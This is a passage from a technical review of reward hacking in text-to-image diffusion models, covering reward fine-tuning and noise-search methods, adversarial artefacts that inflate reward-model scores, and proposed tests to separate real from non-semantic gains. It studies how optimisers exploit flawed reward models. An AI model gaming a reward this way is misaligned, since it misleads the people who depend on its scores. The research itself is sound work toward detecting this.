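Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, derived the same product for a different search. They kept an image generator fixed and adjusted its input to make a classifier more confident, to recover what the classifier's private training images looked like. The classifier's gradients were very noisy, and the generator filtered out most of the noise. The part of the gradient along directions in which the generator could change the image was only slightly larger than it would be for a random direction, yet the classifier's confidence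 rose steadily.

A rough estimate shows how much this filter limits an attack through Stable Diffusion 1.4. A 512-pixel image has 786,432 colour values, but the decoder computes them all from a latent of only 16,384 numbers. To first order, the image can therefore change in at most 16,384 independent directions. If the reward gradient points in a random direction relative to these, its component along them has about √(16,384/786,432) = 14% of its full length. The best change the decoder can make would then raise the reward about 14% as much as an unrestricted change of the same length. That is still √16,384 = 128 times the typical gain from a random pixel change of that length. If nothing bounds the size of the change, reward tuning could also make up the difference with a change about seven times as large. The denoising network may restrict the directions further, and nobody seems to have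 measured how reward gradients line up with this decoder.

*How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for an idealised flow model whose training images lie on a smooth surface in pixel space. When a search adjusts a partly noisy image, the model's Jacobian removes every part of the reward gradient that points off that surface. This would rule out meaningless grain, to first order, if the surface contained only natural pictures. But the proof, like Peng and colleagues' derivation, assumes fixed weights, and tuning changes them. The frozen decoder is then the only filter certain to remain, and the generator can learn to draw pictures it would not have drawn before, such as a mouse with a cat's texture.

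The formulas also assume very small steps and a gradient through the whole chain. DRaFT-K updates with a truncated gradient, so the first-order gain is η times the inner product of the truncated and full gradients. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient for K = 1 was nearly perpendicular to those for K above 30, so this calculation cannot fully explain why DRaFT-1 learns so well. They also tried a version of DRaFT-LV that needed less computation because it computed the reward gradient once and reused it for the altered copies. Training became unstable and the generator did not learn effectively, possibly because the reward gradient differed too much even between an image and its copies. If so, the linear approximation for these rewards may hold only over very short distances.

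### One set of weights for every prompt

A real update averages over B images, each with its own Jacobian Jᵢ and reward gradient gᵢ. To first order, the average score then rises by

η‖(1/B) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀgᵢ‖²

Suppose each vector Jᵢᵀgᵢ has length L. The gain is ηL² if they all point the same way, but only ηL²/B if they are all perpendicular to one another, which is one sixteenth as much in a batch of sixteen. Tuning therefore favours weight changes that raise the score on many images at once.

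The formula supports the parallel with universal perturbations, although Clark and colleagues do not draw this inference. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built one pattern by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the classifier on a photograph, they added the smallest change that would, then shrank the pattern if it had become too large. With no colour value changed by more than 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones, even though there were 1,000 categories. *CD-UAP* (2020) notes that later researchers also used generative models to make such patterns.

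The effects of reward tuning also extend well beyond the training prompts. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on HPSv2 with only 45 animal names, and the resulting style appeared in pictures of other subjects. When Prabhudesai and colleagues tuned on the LAION aesthetic score with a set of animal names, the average score rose from 5.73 to 8.94 on those animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 on animals outside the set. Sometimes the style spread too far, and Clark and colleagues' generators drew detailed pictures even for prompts that asked for a simple drawing.

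The learned pattern may still be meaningful, since a real improvement in lighting or composition would spread in the same way. The parallel with universal perturbations is also imperfect, because a universal perturbation adds the same pixel values to every photograph, while a tuned generator can fit a texture to the object it draws.

### The same algorithm on preference scores

When Clark and colleagues tuned generators on the aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first, but the generators later collapsed and produced very similar high-scoring images. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training did not prevent this, so the collapse probably didn't depend on a few faulty units. They also tried rewarding differences between the images in a batch. Giving a large weight to a learned measure of visual difference made the images more varied but overly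 stylised, and the aesthetic score fell. Collapse is weak evidence for an adversarial effect because the original objective doesn't reward variety.

To measure overfitting, they tuned on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. They compared early stopping, a KL penalty, and scaling down the finished LoRA adapter as remedies. Scaling gave the best trade-off between the two scores. It also takes less compute, because one training run yields a generator at every scale, while each strength of KL penalty needs its own run. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because they computed it only at the last denoising step. Scaling shrinks useful and useless changes alike, so its success is little evidence of whether the useless ones were adversarial.

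The reverse test, tuning on PickScore and checking on HPSv2, is evidence against a purely adversarial explanation. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875. The increase was about 23% of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 itself, and enough to beat every untuned generator in the comparison, including the much larger SDXL (0.2773). If tuning had only exploited quirks specific to PickScore, the HPSv2 score should not have risen. But some of the gain may come from flaws that the two reward models share through CLIP.

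Human judgements are better evidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses to each of two questions about pictures from generators tuned on HPSv2. People judged AlignProp's picture to be of better quality than the untuned generator's 79.2% of the time, and more consistent with the prompt 65.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues' ReFL generator won 58.8% of comparisons with the untuned one on real users' prompts. In an example from Clark and colleagues that anyone can check by eye, a generator tuned on three rewards together almost always drew what the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" asked for, while the original did so less than half the time. At least some of the rise in score therefore came from better pictures, though part of it could have come from non-semantic features.

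These experiments date from 2023 and used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Clark and colleagues treated the classifier attack and reward hacking as separate topics, but Kim and Sim later connected them. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking to applying the same reward to successive denoising steps that serve different purposes. This explanation fits the rapid collapse that Prabhudesai and colleagues saw when they passed the gradient through all 50 steps. It fits Clark and colleagues' results less well, because they saw collapse in a comparison that included methods passing the gradient through only one step.

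Direct reward fine-tuning is still in use, but much recent work leaves the generator's weights unchanged. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls direct tuning promising but criticises it for needing a lot of computation and lacking flexibility. The alternatives it lists use the reward gradient to adjust part of the generator's input, such as the starting noise, while the generator makes each picture.

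## Visual artefacts that raise the score in reward-tuned images

*Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (Jacq, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect similar to the one Clark and colleagues saw, though Clark's group set out to fool a classifier and Jacq's did not. Jacq's group tuned an image generator at Google DeepMind to match a single word ("red", "Picasso" or "watercolor"), and the reward was the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the picture and the word.

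The generator draws images of ImageNet categories from a category label instead of a prompt. It needs only two denoising steps because it was distilled, meaning that it was trained as a fast "student" to imitate a slow "teacher" model. It works directly on pixels, so no frozen decoder filters the reward gradient.

Jacq and colleagues made all their example pictures by asking for a bullfinch, with the same starting noise and later random numbers each time. Any difference between two pictures therefore comes from the tuning.

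| Method | What the tuning adjusts | What the pictures look like |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | weights, with the gradient through the last step | same content, with red shadows, cubic shapes or patchy textures, and less sharp |
| DRaFT-2 | weights, with the gradient through both steps | entirely red for "red", and much worse in quality |
| HyperNoise | the starting noise | broad colour shifts: blue for "Picasso", white for "watercolor" |
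| RMMD, their own method | weights, with a pull towards the original generator | subtle changes, close to the original |

### Two ways to match the word "red"

Jacq and colleagues describe the DRaFT-1 changes as "adversarial artifacts" that exploit CLIP's features. The description fits because the bird and the scene stay the same while added marks make the picture match the word better. The method also makes this outcome likely, because the first of the two steps probably settles most of the layout and the gradient reaches the weights only through the second. The model therefore mostly learns to alter a picture whose content is already fixed.

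The artefacts do carry some meaning. A red shadow is red, cubic shapes recall Picasso's cubism, and real watercolours have patchy textures. These pictures, like the cat-textured mouse, are adversarial in a looser sense than the panda. Jacq and colleagues also say that DRaFT-1 makes only high-frequency changes, but a shadow or a cube seems coarser than grain. They did not measure how much of the score came from the artefacts.

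The all-red picture from DRaFT-2 is closer to a literal reading of the reward. Anyone would agree that it matches the word "red". If the true preference r* were just redness, r and r* would both have risen. They diverge only because the experimenters also wanted a good picture of a bullfinch, which their reward did not measure.

A reward with no neural network in it leads to the same result. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, tuned SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image generator, on a redness formula:

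r(x) = (1/100) · (R − ½(G + B))

A reward that increases with red intensity and decreases with green and blue has the same gradient at every pixel, so it has no hidden pattern to exploit. Even so, direct fine-tuning on this reward collapsed to pure red images after a few training steps unless the learning rate was lowered.

Fine grain can also appear because the reward was designed to favour it. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator to make pictures that are hard to compress as JPEG files. When they optimised too far, the pictures showed strong high-frequency texture and lost their subject. Since the tuning deliberately rewarded hard-to-compress detail, a noisy look alone does not show that a generator has exploited an error in its reward model.

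### Reward against fidelity

Jacq and colleagues measured the damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A classifier called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. If μ and C are the mean and covariance of the features in each set,

FID = ‖μ_gen − μ_real‖² + Tr(C_gen + C_real − 2(C_gen C_real)^½)

Before any reward tuning, the slow teacher had an FID of 1.19 (lower is better) at 64 pixels, and its eight-step student had 1.26. At 512 pixels, the two-step student began at about 5.4. Tuning was then run with different reward weights, and FID and reward were each computed on sets of 50,000 images. For each method, only the best trade-offs were kept, meaning those that no other result beat on both measures.

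Their own method, Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation (RMMD), gave better trade-offs than DRaFT and HyperNoise in every setting they tried. It takes a picture from the current generator, adds noise to it, removes the noise in one step and scores the result, x̂. To first order, the update pushes x̂ in the direction

λ∇r(x̂) − (m_tuned − m_ref)

Here m_tuned and m_ref are the average clean pictures that the tuned generator and a frozen copy of the original predict from the same noisy input. The bracket pulls the generator back when its predictions drift from the original's, and λ sets how far they can drift for a given reward gradient. An added penalty on squared differences from the original's predictions limits the drift further. Jacq and colleagues gave DRaFT a similar squared penalty in this comparison because DRaFT did much better with one.

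RMMD's advantage was largest for the two rewards that use neural networks, CLIP similarity to "red" and the Inception Score. The Inception Score is high when a classifier is confident about each picture and its predicted labels vary across pictures. The advantage was smaller for two pixel formulas that rewarded greyness and smoothness. This is expected if staying close to the original prevents exploits that exist only in networks, but the penalty could also help for other reasons.

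FID cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure, since it rises both for red shadows and for an all-red picture. It would also rise for an excellent watercolour, because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so some increase in FID is unavoidable with these rewards. At 64 pixels, Jacq and colleagues illustrate successful tuning with pictures from generators whose FID is up to 8, about six times the starting value.

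### Worse prompt-following under a preference reward

Eyring and colleagues also tuned SANA-Sprint on a more realistic reward, a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and an updated HPSv2. They checked the results with GenEval, which uses an object detector to test whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Direct fine-tuning lowered GenEval scores, while their method, HyperNoise, raised them with the same reward.

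| Denoising steps | Original | Direct fine-tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

HyperNoise leaves the generator g alone and trains a small add-on f that shifts the starting noise x_T. It minimises

E[ ½‖f(x_T)‖² − r(g(x_T + f(x_T))) ]

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the shifted noise and ordinary noise. Passing two distributions through the same fixed generator cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so limiting the change in the noise also limits the change in the pictures. The approximation is good only if f changes slowly as its input changes, a condition that Eyring and colleagues do not enforce during training. The approximation's worst-case error also grows with the number of values in the noise array.

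HyperNoise's success shows that the combined reward contains useful information about prompts. Direct fine-tuning must have raised the reward in some other way, and Eyring and colleagues say that "drastic artifacts" contributed greatly. Their evidence is pictures for prompts such as "A red dog and a green cat". They did not remove the artefacts and rescore the pictures, so the artefacts' contribution to the reward is unknown. The comparison with HyperNoise also changes two things at once, because direct fine-tuning apparently had no penalty to match HyperNoise's penalty on f.

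The drop from 0.70 to 0.67 at one step is the clearest evidence of harm, because both methods used one-step generation in training. Running the tuned weights for four steps applies them to noise levels they were not trained on, and this mismatch may explain some of the larger drop at four steps.

Using a smaller LoRA adapter did not reduce the harm from reward tuning. With direct fine-tuning and one-step generation, GenEval was 0.67 at rank 128, 0.68 at rank 64, 0.65 at rank 16 and 0.59 at rank 8. If low rank limited the search for exploits, the smallest adapter should have done the least harm, but it scored lowest. This may be because an adapter with few weights can learn only crude changes that apply to every image.

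### The noise that ReFL learned

The clearest early reports of fine, noisy artefacts concern models tuned on ImageReward. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* compared several ways of tuning Stable Diffusion 2 with this reward model, using 1.5 million prompts. The models tuned with ReFL produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and some DRaFT images had the same fault.

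| Method | ImageReward (tuned on) | LAION aesthetic score (held out) | Human rank among tuned generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL had by far the highest score but ranked fourth of five in human preference, behind a method with about a third of its score. This ranking is indirect because raters compared each method only with the policy-gradient generator. It also doesn't show that ReFL made worse pictures than the original model, and in Xu and colleagues' own test, people preferred ReFL's pictures. The held-out aesthetic score would have been little help in detecting this mismatch, because it rose slightly for ReFL and fell for DRaFT, which ranked higher in human preference.

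Some of the excess detail could come from following the prompts crudely, since many of the test prompts ask for "highly detailed" or "intricate" pictures. That can't explain all of it, because Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, also found high-frequency noise with the plain prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" when they followed ImageReward's gradient.

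Li and colleagues removed the noise by training the generator with only the gradient of a second reward model, which scores latents instead of pixels. They kept adjusting this second model to agree with ImageReward's preferences, so ImageReward still determined which pictures counted as better. This suggests that the noise came more from the fine structure of ImageReward's gradient than from the preferences it had learned. A reward model that receives only the smaller latent may also be less able to push the generator towards pixel-level grain.

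Other artefacts may appear only because the reward doesn't penalise them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible fault, such as a distorted object. If such faults had no effect on a model's scores, the clean picture would score higher in about half the pairs. It did so in 53% of pairs with HPS and about 68% with ImageReward (counting ties as half), so these faults don't seem to raise the score from either model. With the LAION aesthetic predictor, the clean picture scored higher in only 42% of pairs, which hints that the faults do raise its scores, although the two pictures in a pair may differ in other ways.

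### Testing whether a gain is non-semantic

A direct test would change the fine pattern of a tuned picture, leave its content alone and see whether the gain in score survives. The picture to compare it with is the original generator's, made from the same prompt and starting noise. If T is the change, the share of the gain that survives is

[ r(T(x_tuned)) − r(T(x_orig)) ] / [ r(x_tuned) − r(x_orig) ]

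Suppose tuning raises a picture's score from 0.2 to 1.2, and a mild blur lowers the original's score to 0.1 and the tuned version's to 0.5. The gain from tuning shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so 60% of it depended on detail that the blur removed. That part of the gain was probably non-semantic if people see no loss of quality from the blur, but some of it may have been real sharpness if they do.

If a reward model shrinks pictures to 224 pixels, first reducing a 1,024-pixel picture to 512 may barely change the model's input. A blur or resize is useful only if it removes detail that is still visible at 224 pixels. Even then, it will barely change a red shadow, even if the shadow is adversarial.

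Random noise is a weaker test than it seems. If ε is noise of size σ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then for small σ

E[r(x + ε)] ≈ r(x) + ½σ² · Tr(H)

H is zero for a linear score, so noise can expose an image that sits on a narrow peak of the score, but not one that gained its score by moving steadily along a slope. The linearity hypothesis predicts images of the second kind.

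An optimised pattern can survive JPEG compression but not resizing, so a tester should try both. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used images optimised to steer vision-language models and measured how much accuracy the models lost when the image file changed. Resizing lowered accuracy by 21 to 39 percentage points. JPEG compression at quality 95 lowered it by only about 5 and 4 points on two models, but by 34 on a third. Almost all of that loss came from the step that averages colour over 2-by-2 pixel blocks, and JPEG without this step was harmless.

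A held-out reward and human judges help to separate faint patterns from literal exploits.

| Test | Fine non-semantic pattern | Literal exploit, such as an all-red picture | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, resize or recompress, then rescore | most of the gain disappears | the gain survives | most of the gain survives |
| Held-out reward with the same goal | little gain, unless the models share the flaw | a gain | a gain |
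| People judge whether the picture fits the stated goal | no change | a better fit | a better fit |
| People judge the picture as a whole | no change or worse | worse | better |

No published study seems to have rescored reward-tuned images after blurring, recompressing or resizing them. This test would be easy to run, since it needs only pairs of finished images and a reward model. Without it, the claim that artefacts cause these images' high scores is based mainly on how the images look.

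Held-out scores and human judgements are more common. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuning on HPS raised the aesthetic score but did not consistently raise PickScore. *ROCM* (2025) reports that actual preference rose and then fell as the penalty for leaving the original generator weakened. Its user study, with 10 participants and 300 pairs of images, compared tuning methods and did not look for the cause of the decline.

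The same divergence occurs with much newer models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, separately, on a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes. Both scores kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. They had trained the second reward model on pictures with random pixel noise and altered colours to make it less sensitive to low-level detail. Random noise gives little protection against coordinated changes, so this training does not rule out an adversarial effect. But the exploits they describe are easy to see and name: garbled text that nobody requested, and photorealism in pictures that should have been cartoons.

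## Searching the starting noise while the generator stays fixed

A developer who wants higher scores does not have to change the generator. The alternative is to keep its weights fixed and look for starting noise from which it draws a high-scoring picture:

maximise over x_T: r(x₀(θ, c, x_T), c)

Searching the starting noise is the closest match to an ordinary adversarial attack, because the generator and reward model both stay frozen and the search handles one image at a time. The generator should also protect best against adversarial examples in this setting, because Huang and colleagues' proof about filtering the reward gradient requires fixed weights.

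### A dog that CLIP scores as a cat

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ran such a search with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs are an older kind of generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture in a single pass. *FuseDream* adjusted these numbers by gradient ascent to raise CLIP's similarity between the picture and a text, and relied on BigGAN to keep the pictures natural.

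One example started from a picture of a dog and used the text "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose as intended, but the picture still showed a dog, with only slightly different colours. A sign attack on the pixels of a natural image also produced a much higher score for an almost identical picture.

Their remedy was to average the score over random versions of the picture, made by changing its colours, shifting it, resizing it and cutting out patches. When they raised this average, which they call AugCLIP, the dog soon became a white cat, and the plain CLIP score rose about as much as before. Raising the plain score had not raised the average, so the dog's gain did not hold up when the picture was rescored. This comes close to the rescoring test that nobody seems to have run on reward-tuned images.

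The linear case suggests why averaging helps. For a score w·x, averaging over k shifted copies of the picture replaces w with the average of k shifted copies of w. If weights at neighbouring positions are unrelated, the typical weight shrinks by a factor of √k, so with 16 shifts an attack aligned with the weights gains only a quarter as much. Averaging over small shifts hardly changes weights that respond to something broad, such as the outline of a cat. Averaging over random pixel noise would not help in this way, because it leaves w unchanged. Kim and Sim's smoothing uses worst-case changes to the image instead of random ones.

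The dog is a single example, and Liu and colleagues give no rate for such failures. They also blame the search, which tends to get stuck near its starting point, so they start it from the best of 10,000 random pictures. But a search that was merely stuck would not have raised the score, so the example is good evidence that a fixed generator can produce adversarial images for CLIP.

### Keeping the noise plausible

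Diffusion models offer far more numbers to adjust. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 50 steps, and they optimised all of that noise along with the starting array. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search adjusts over 800,000 numbers, more than the finished picture has colour values. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) is therefore a broader search than the formula above describes, and in their tests it raised the reward faster than adjusting the starting noise alone.

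DNO took a few minutes per picture to raise the average LAION aesthetic score from 5.37 to 8.59, close to what AlignProp reached by tuning the generator's weights. Picking the best of many random pictures reached only 6.53 in ten minutes.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward has a shortcut, and the optimised pictures are barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. In the second, which is the only kind they study, the original generator would no longer plausibly make the pictures. In their example, the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the average of all pixel values, and the duck was white after 50 gradient steps.

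They trace this to improbable noise. An array of n independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a Euclidean length close to √n. For the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent, the typical length is 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An optimiser can easily move to arrays that random sampling would never produce and that the denoising network was not trained on.

To prevent this, they cut the noise into m short vectors zᵢ of k numbers each, with k = 2 by default, and measure how far the mean and covariance of these vectors are from their expected values:

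M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σᵢ zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

Standard inequalities give upper bounds, p₁ and p₂, on the probability that true Gaussian noise would deviate this much. For the mean, the bound is 2·exp(−mM₁²/2k). With 8,192 pairs, an M₁ of only 0.05 has a probability of at most 1.2%. The search then maximises

r + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where the average runs over random shuffles of the array and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

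The penalty slowed the search slightly and kept more of the black animals black. It had a smaller effect with learned rewards. When the search targeted the aesthetic score, the held-out HPSv2 score and PickScore fell without the penalty but not with it.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, a forerunner of HyperNoise, searched only the starting noise ε and used generators that need a single step. A gradient through one step is cheap, so a picture takes 20 to 50 seconds. Their penalty concerns only the length of the noise, and the search maximises the reward plus

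K(ε) = (n − 1)·log‖ε‖ − ½‖ε‖²

This term is largest when ‖ε‖ = √(n − 1), which is almost exactly the typical length. They also cap the gradient and combine four reward models. They stop early, after 50 steps, because they expect the true optimum to be an adversarial image.

Much of the improvement from this search is real. It raised the GenEval score of SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, from 0.49 to 0.62, and people preferred the optimised picture to the original in 77% of comparisons. When Eyring and colleagues left one of the four rewards out of the search, at least 80% of the pictures still improved on that reward in most cases. When the reward was a simple colour formula, the search changed the colour of a car and then the background, but it did not end with a solid block of colour, as direct fine-tuning had.

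In one comparison, some of the gain in reward may have been wasted. On a set of prompts about colours, optimising CLIPScore alone raised CLIPScore by 0.12 and colour accuracy by 9.7 points. Optimising all four rewards raised CLIPScore by only 0.08 but accuracy by 21.7 points. The extra CLIPScore from optimising it alone evidently did little for the colours, though the other three rewards also added information that CLIPScore lacks.

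Neither penalty constrains how values are arranged in the noise array. ReNO's depends only on the array's length as a vector. DNO's averages over shuffles, so in expectation it depends only on which values the array contains. An optimiser could therefore rearrange the values of an ordinary noise array into any pattern without increasing either penalty. Since an adversarial example depends on coordination between many values, these penalties can stop the noise from becoming statistically odd overall without preventing an attack.

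### A penalty on the pictures

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, also consider limits on the noise insufficient, but for a different reason. Their Proposition 1 says that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. The proof replaces the generator with a toy process that multiplies its state by a number θ at each of T steps and adds noise of variance σ²:

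x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t

Two starting values z₁ and z₂ then lead to Gaussian outputs with the same variance and with means θᵀz₁ and θᵀz₂, where the superscript T is the number of steps. For |θ| > 1, the KL divergence between them is

KL = [θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1))] · (z₁ − z₂)²

A large enough θ can make the factor in square brackets as large as one likes. With σ = 1 and 50 steps, it is about 0.1 for θ = 1.1 and 49.5 for θ = 10. For a fixed θ, however, the factor is constant, so starting values that are close enough give close outputs. The proof therefore shows that no single noise limit is safe for every generator, but it does not rule out a safe limit for a given generator. It also does not apply directly to DNO's penalty, which limits how unusual the noise is, not how far it has moved.

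Zhai and colleagues penalise the change in the pictures instead. Ideally they would use the KL divergence between the images that the optimised noise and the original noise z₀ lead to, but nobody can compute this for a real diffusion model. They substitute

β · (S₀ − S), where S = Σₜ σₜ²‖s(x_t)‖²

Here s is the model's estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, σₜ² comes from the noise schedule, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. Unlike a true KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, this substitute can be negative, and it is zero even for completely different pictures if their sums are equal. The justification for using it therefore has to come from experiments.

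The clearest of these tests prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for black animals and rewarded brightness. After 50 optimisation steps, DNO's picture was overly white and unrealistic even with its noise penalty, while MIRA's still matched the prompt. When the reward was darkness, DNO's picture of a white cat became almost completely black. The table gives average rewards over 45 animals.

| Reward | Original | DNO | MIRA |
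|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.945 | 0.805 |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 1.044 | 0.894 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.367 | 9.044 | 5.646 |
| PickScore | 20.390 | 25.568 | 21.161 |

MIRA kept 87% of DNO's gain in brightness, so its penalty did more than weaken the search. But a white duck, like the all-red pictures, is a literal exploit, so the experiment shows that MIRA reduces departures from the prompt, not that it resists adversarial examples.

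With the aesthetic score, a learned reward, MIRA kept less than 8% of the gain. Its pictures were far closer to the original generator's output. Their distance from it on CMMD, which compares sets of images, was 0.063, against 0.281 for DNO. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's picture to DNO's in 80.30% of comparisons. Much of this advantage might come from optimising less. Picking the best of 50 random pictures gave a higher aesthetic score (6.11) than MIRA and took about a third of the time. A fairer test would stop DNO when it reached MIRA's score and then compare the pictures.

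The margins were smaller when HPSv2 was the reward and the generators were newer. People chose MIRA over DNO 55.75% of the time on SDXL, and over ReNO 63.35% of the time on SDXL-Turbo. DNO seems to damage pictures when it pushes the aesthetic score to 9. GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred DNO's pictures to the untouched ones in only 42% of comparisons, although it was instructed to mark down oversaturated and oversharpened images.

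### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search* (SES), restrict the search itself. They split the starting noise with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse variation from fine. In the version they use, each level replaces every block of 2 by 2 values with one scaled sum and three differences. The next level does the same to the sums. After J levels, the sums number

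D′ = D / 4ᴶ

where D is the size of the whole array. An SDXL latent has 4 channels of 128 by 128 cells, or 65,536 values. With J = 4, only 256 remain to search, and each one sets the average noise in a block of 16 by 16 cells, which covers 128 by 128 pixels of the picture. SES freezes the other 65,280 values. Because the transform is orthogonal, the 256 sums are themselves ordinary Gaussian numbers.

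The search needs no gradient. It uses the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Describe the 256 values by a Gaussian distribution, starting with mean 0 and variance 1 for each.
2. Draw ten candidates, combine each with the frozen detail, generate the ten pictures and score them.
3. Keep the five best candidates found so far.
4. Move the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the five, and repeat until the budget of 200 pictures runs out.

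Searching the starting noise raised SDXL's aesthetic score from 5.22 to 6.55. Picking the best of 200 random pictures reached 6.35, so the gain over random sampling is modest.

Ye and colleagues justify the restriction by predicting how strongly the image responds to noise at different frequencies. They assume that each spatial frequency ω evolves separately during sampling, and that the network denoises as well as possible given that frequency's typical strength. This strength falls with frequency as P(ω) ∝ |ω|^(−β) in real images and, to a lesser degree, in latents. Coarse structure therefore emerges from the noise early in sampling and fine structure late.

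Let σ_ω and α_ω be the amounts of noise and image in the mixture when frequency ω emerges. Before that point, a small change to the starting noise shrinks along with the noise, by a factor of σ_ω. After it, the network treats the change as part of the image, and the change grows by a factor of 1/α_ω. The frequency emerges when image and noise are equally strong, that is, when σ_ω/α_ω = √P(ω). Multiplying the two factors gives the total gain:

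G(ω) ≈ σ_ω/α_ω = √P(ω) ∝ |ω|^(−β/2)

The measured β for SDXL latents is about 1.29, so doubling the frequency of a change should cut its effect to about 64%. When changes of equal length were added to SDXL's starting noise in eight frequency bands, for 100 prompts, their effect on the result fell steadily with frequency and closely followed a power law.

### Does noise search exploit invisible detail?

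An appendix to *Spectral Evolution Search* states the adversarial account more strongly than anything else in this literature. Ye and colleagues write that hacked images often contain high-frequency noise or artefacts "imperceptible or incomprehensible to human vision", and that such images are essentially adversarial examples. They blame gradient methods such as DNO for climbing along directions that produce such noise or artefacts, and say that freezing the fine part of the starting noise rules this out.

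Their evidence is a set of picture sequences from DNO on SDXL, with PickScore as the reward, shown every five steps. In one, the score rises from 21.81 to 25.07 over 30 steps, but the damage is easy to see, and they call it severe image collapse. They report no frequency spectrum of the damage and did not rescore the pictures after filtering out the fine detail. They did check SES on held-out rewards, where it generally did better than rival methods, but their main comparisons leave out DNO. The pictures support the claim that DNO can damage images while raising PickScore, but they don't show that invisible detail is responsible.

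The appendix also seems to conflict with the power law. If fine changes to the noise barely alter the picture, a search over noise seems unlikely to fill the picture with fine artefacts.

Part of the answer is that "high frequency" means different things in the noise and in the picture. Each latent cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so even the finest variation between cells is much coarser than pixel grain. The decoder produces the grain from the values in each cell. A smooth change across the whole latent could therefore add the same fine texture everywhere, and SES allows such changes. The power law also assumes that frequencies do not mix, but in a real generator a coarse change can add fine detail, for example by turning a plain wall into a leafy hedge.

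The weak effects of many noise components can also add up. If the search can change the noise only by a fixed length, the largest possible increase in score is proportional to the square root of the sum, over all frequencies, of G(ω)² times the squared reward gradient. Suppose the reward gradient, measured in the latent, is equally strong at every frequency. The number of components up to frequency ω grows as ω², so the sum up to ω grows as ω^(2−β), or ω^0.71. SES's grid of 8 by 8 blocks can represent frequencies up to about 4 cycles per side, while the full latent goes up to 64. The searched part therefore contributes (4/64)^0.71, or about 14%, of the sum, and the frozen part contributes the other 86%.

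So each coarse value can matter more than any single fine value, even though the fine values matter more in total. A gradient can coordinate the 65,280 weak fine values, which a search with 200 trials cannot do. The equal-strength assumption is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured the spectrum of a reward gradient in this latent.

Ye and colleagues confirmed in an ablation that the fine noise has some influence. Searching only the high frequencies, again without a gradient, brought the aesthetic score to 5.84, compared with 6.49 for the low frequencies. SDXL's score without search is 5.22 in one of their tables and 5.48 in another, so searching the high frequencies produced between a third and a half of the gain from searching the low ones.

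DNO has another way to change fine detail, because it also controls the noise that the sampler adds later. The power law describes changes to the starting noise, which shrink for much of the sampling process before fine structure emerges. Changes to the later noise have less time to shrink.

Noise search could therefore produce high-frequency artefacts, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they explain the scores. Comparing SES with DNO can't resolve this, because SES drops the gradient, the fine noise and the later noise all at once, and stops at lower scores. A more informative experiment would run gradient ascent on SES's 256 coarse values alone. If the pictures still collapsed as PickScore rose, fine noise could not be the main cause.

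## Measuring how steep the reward is around generated images

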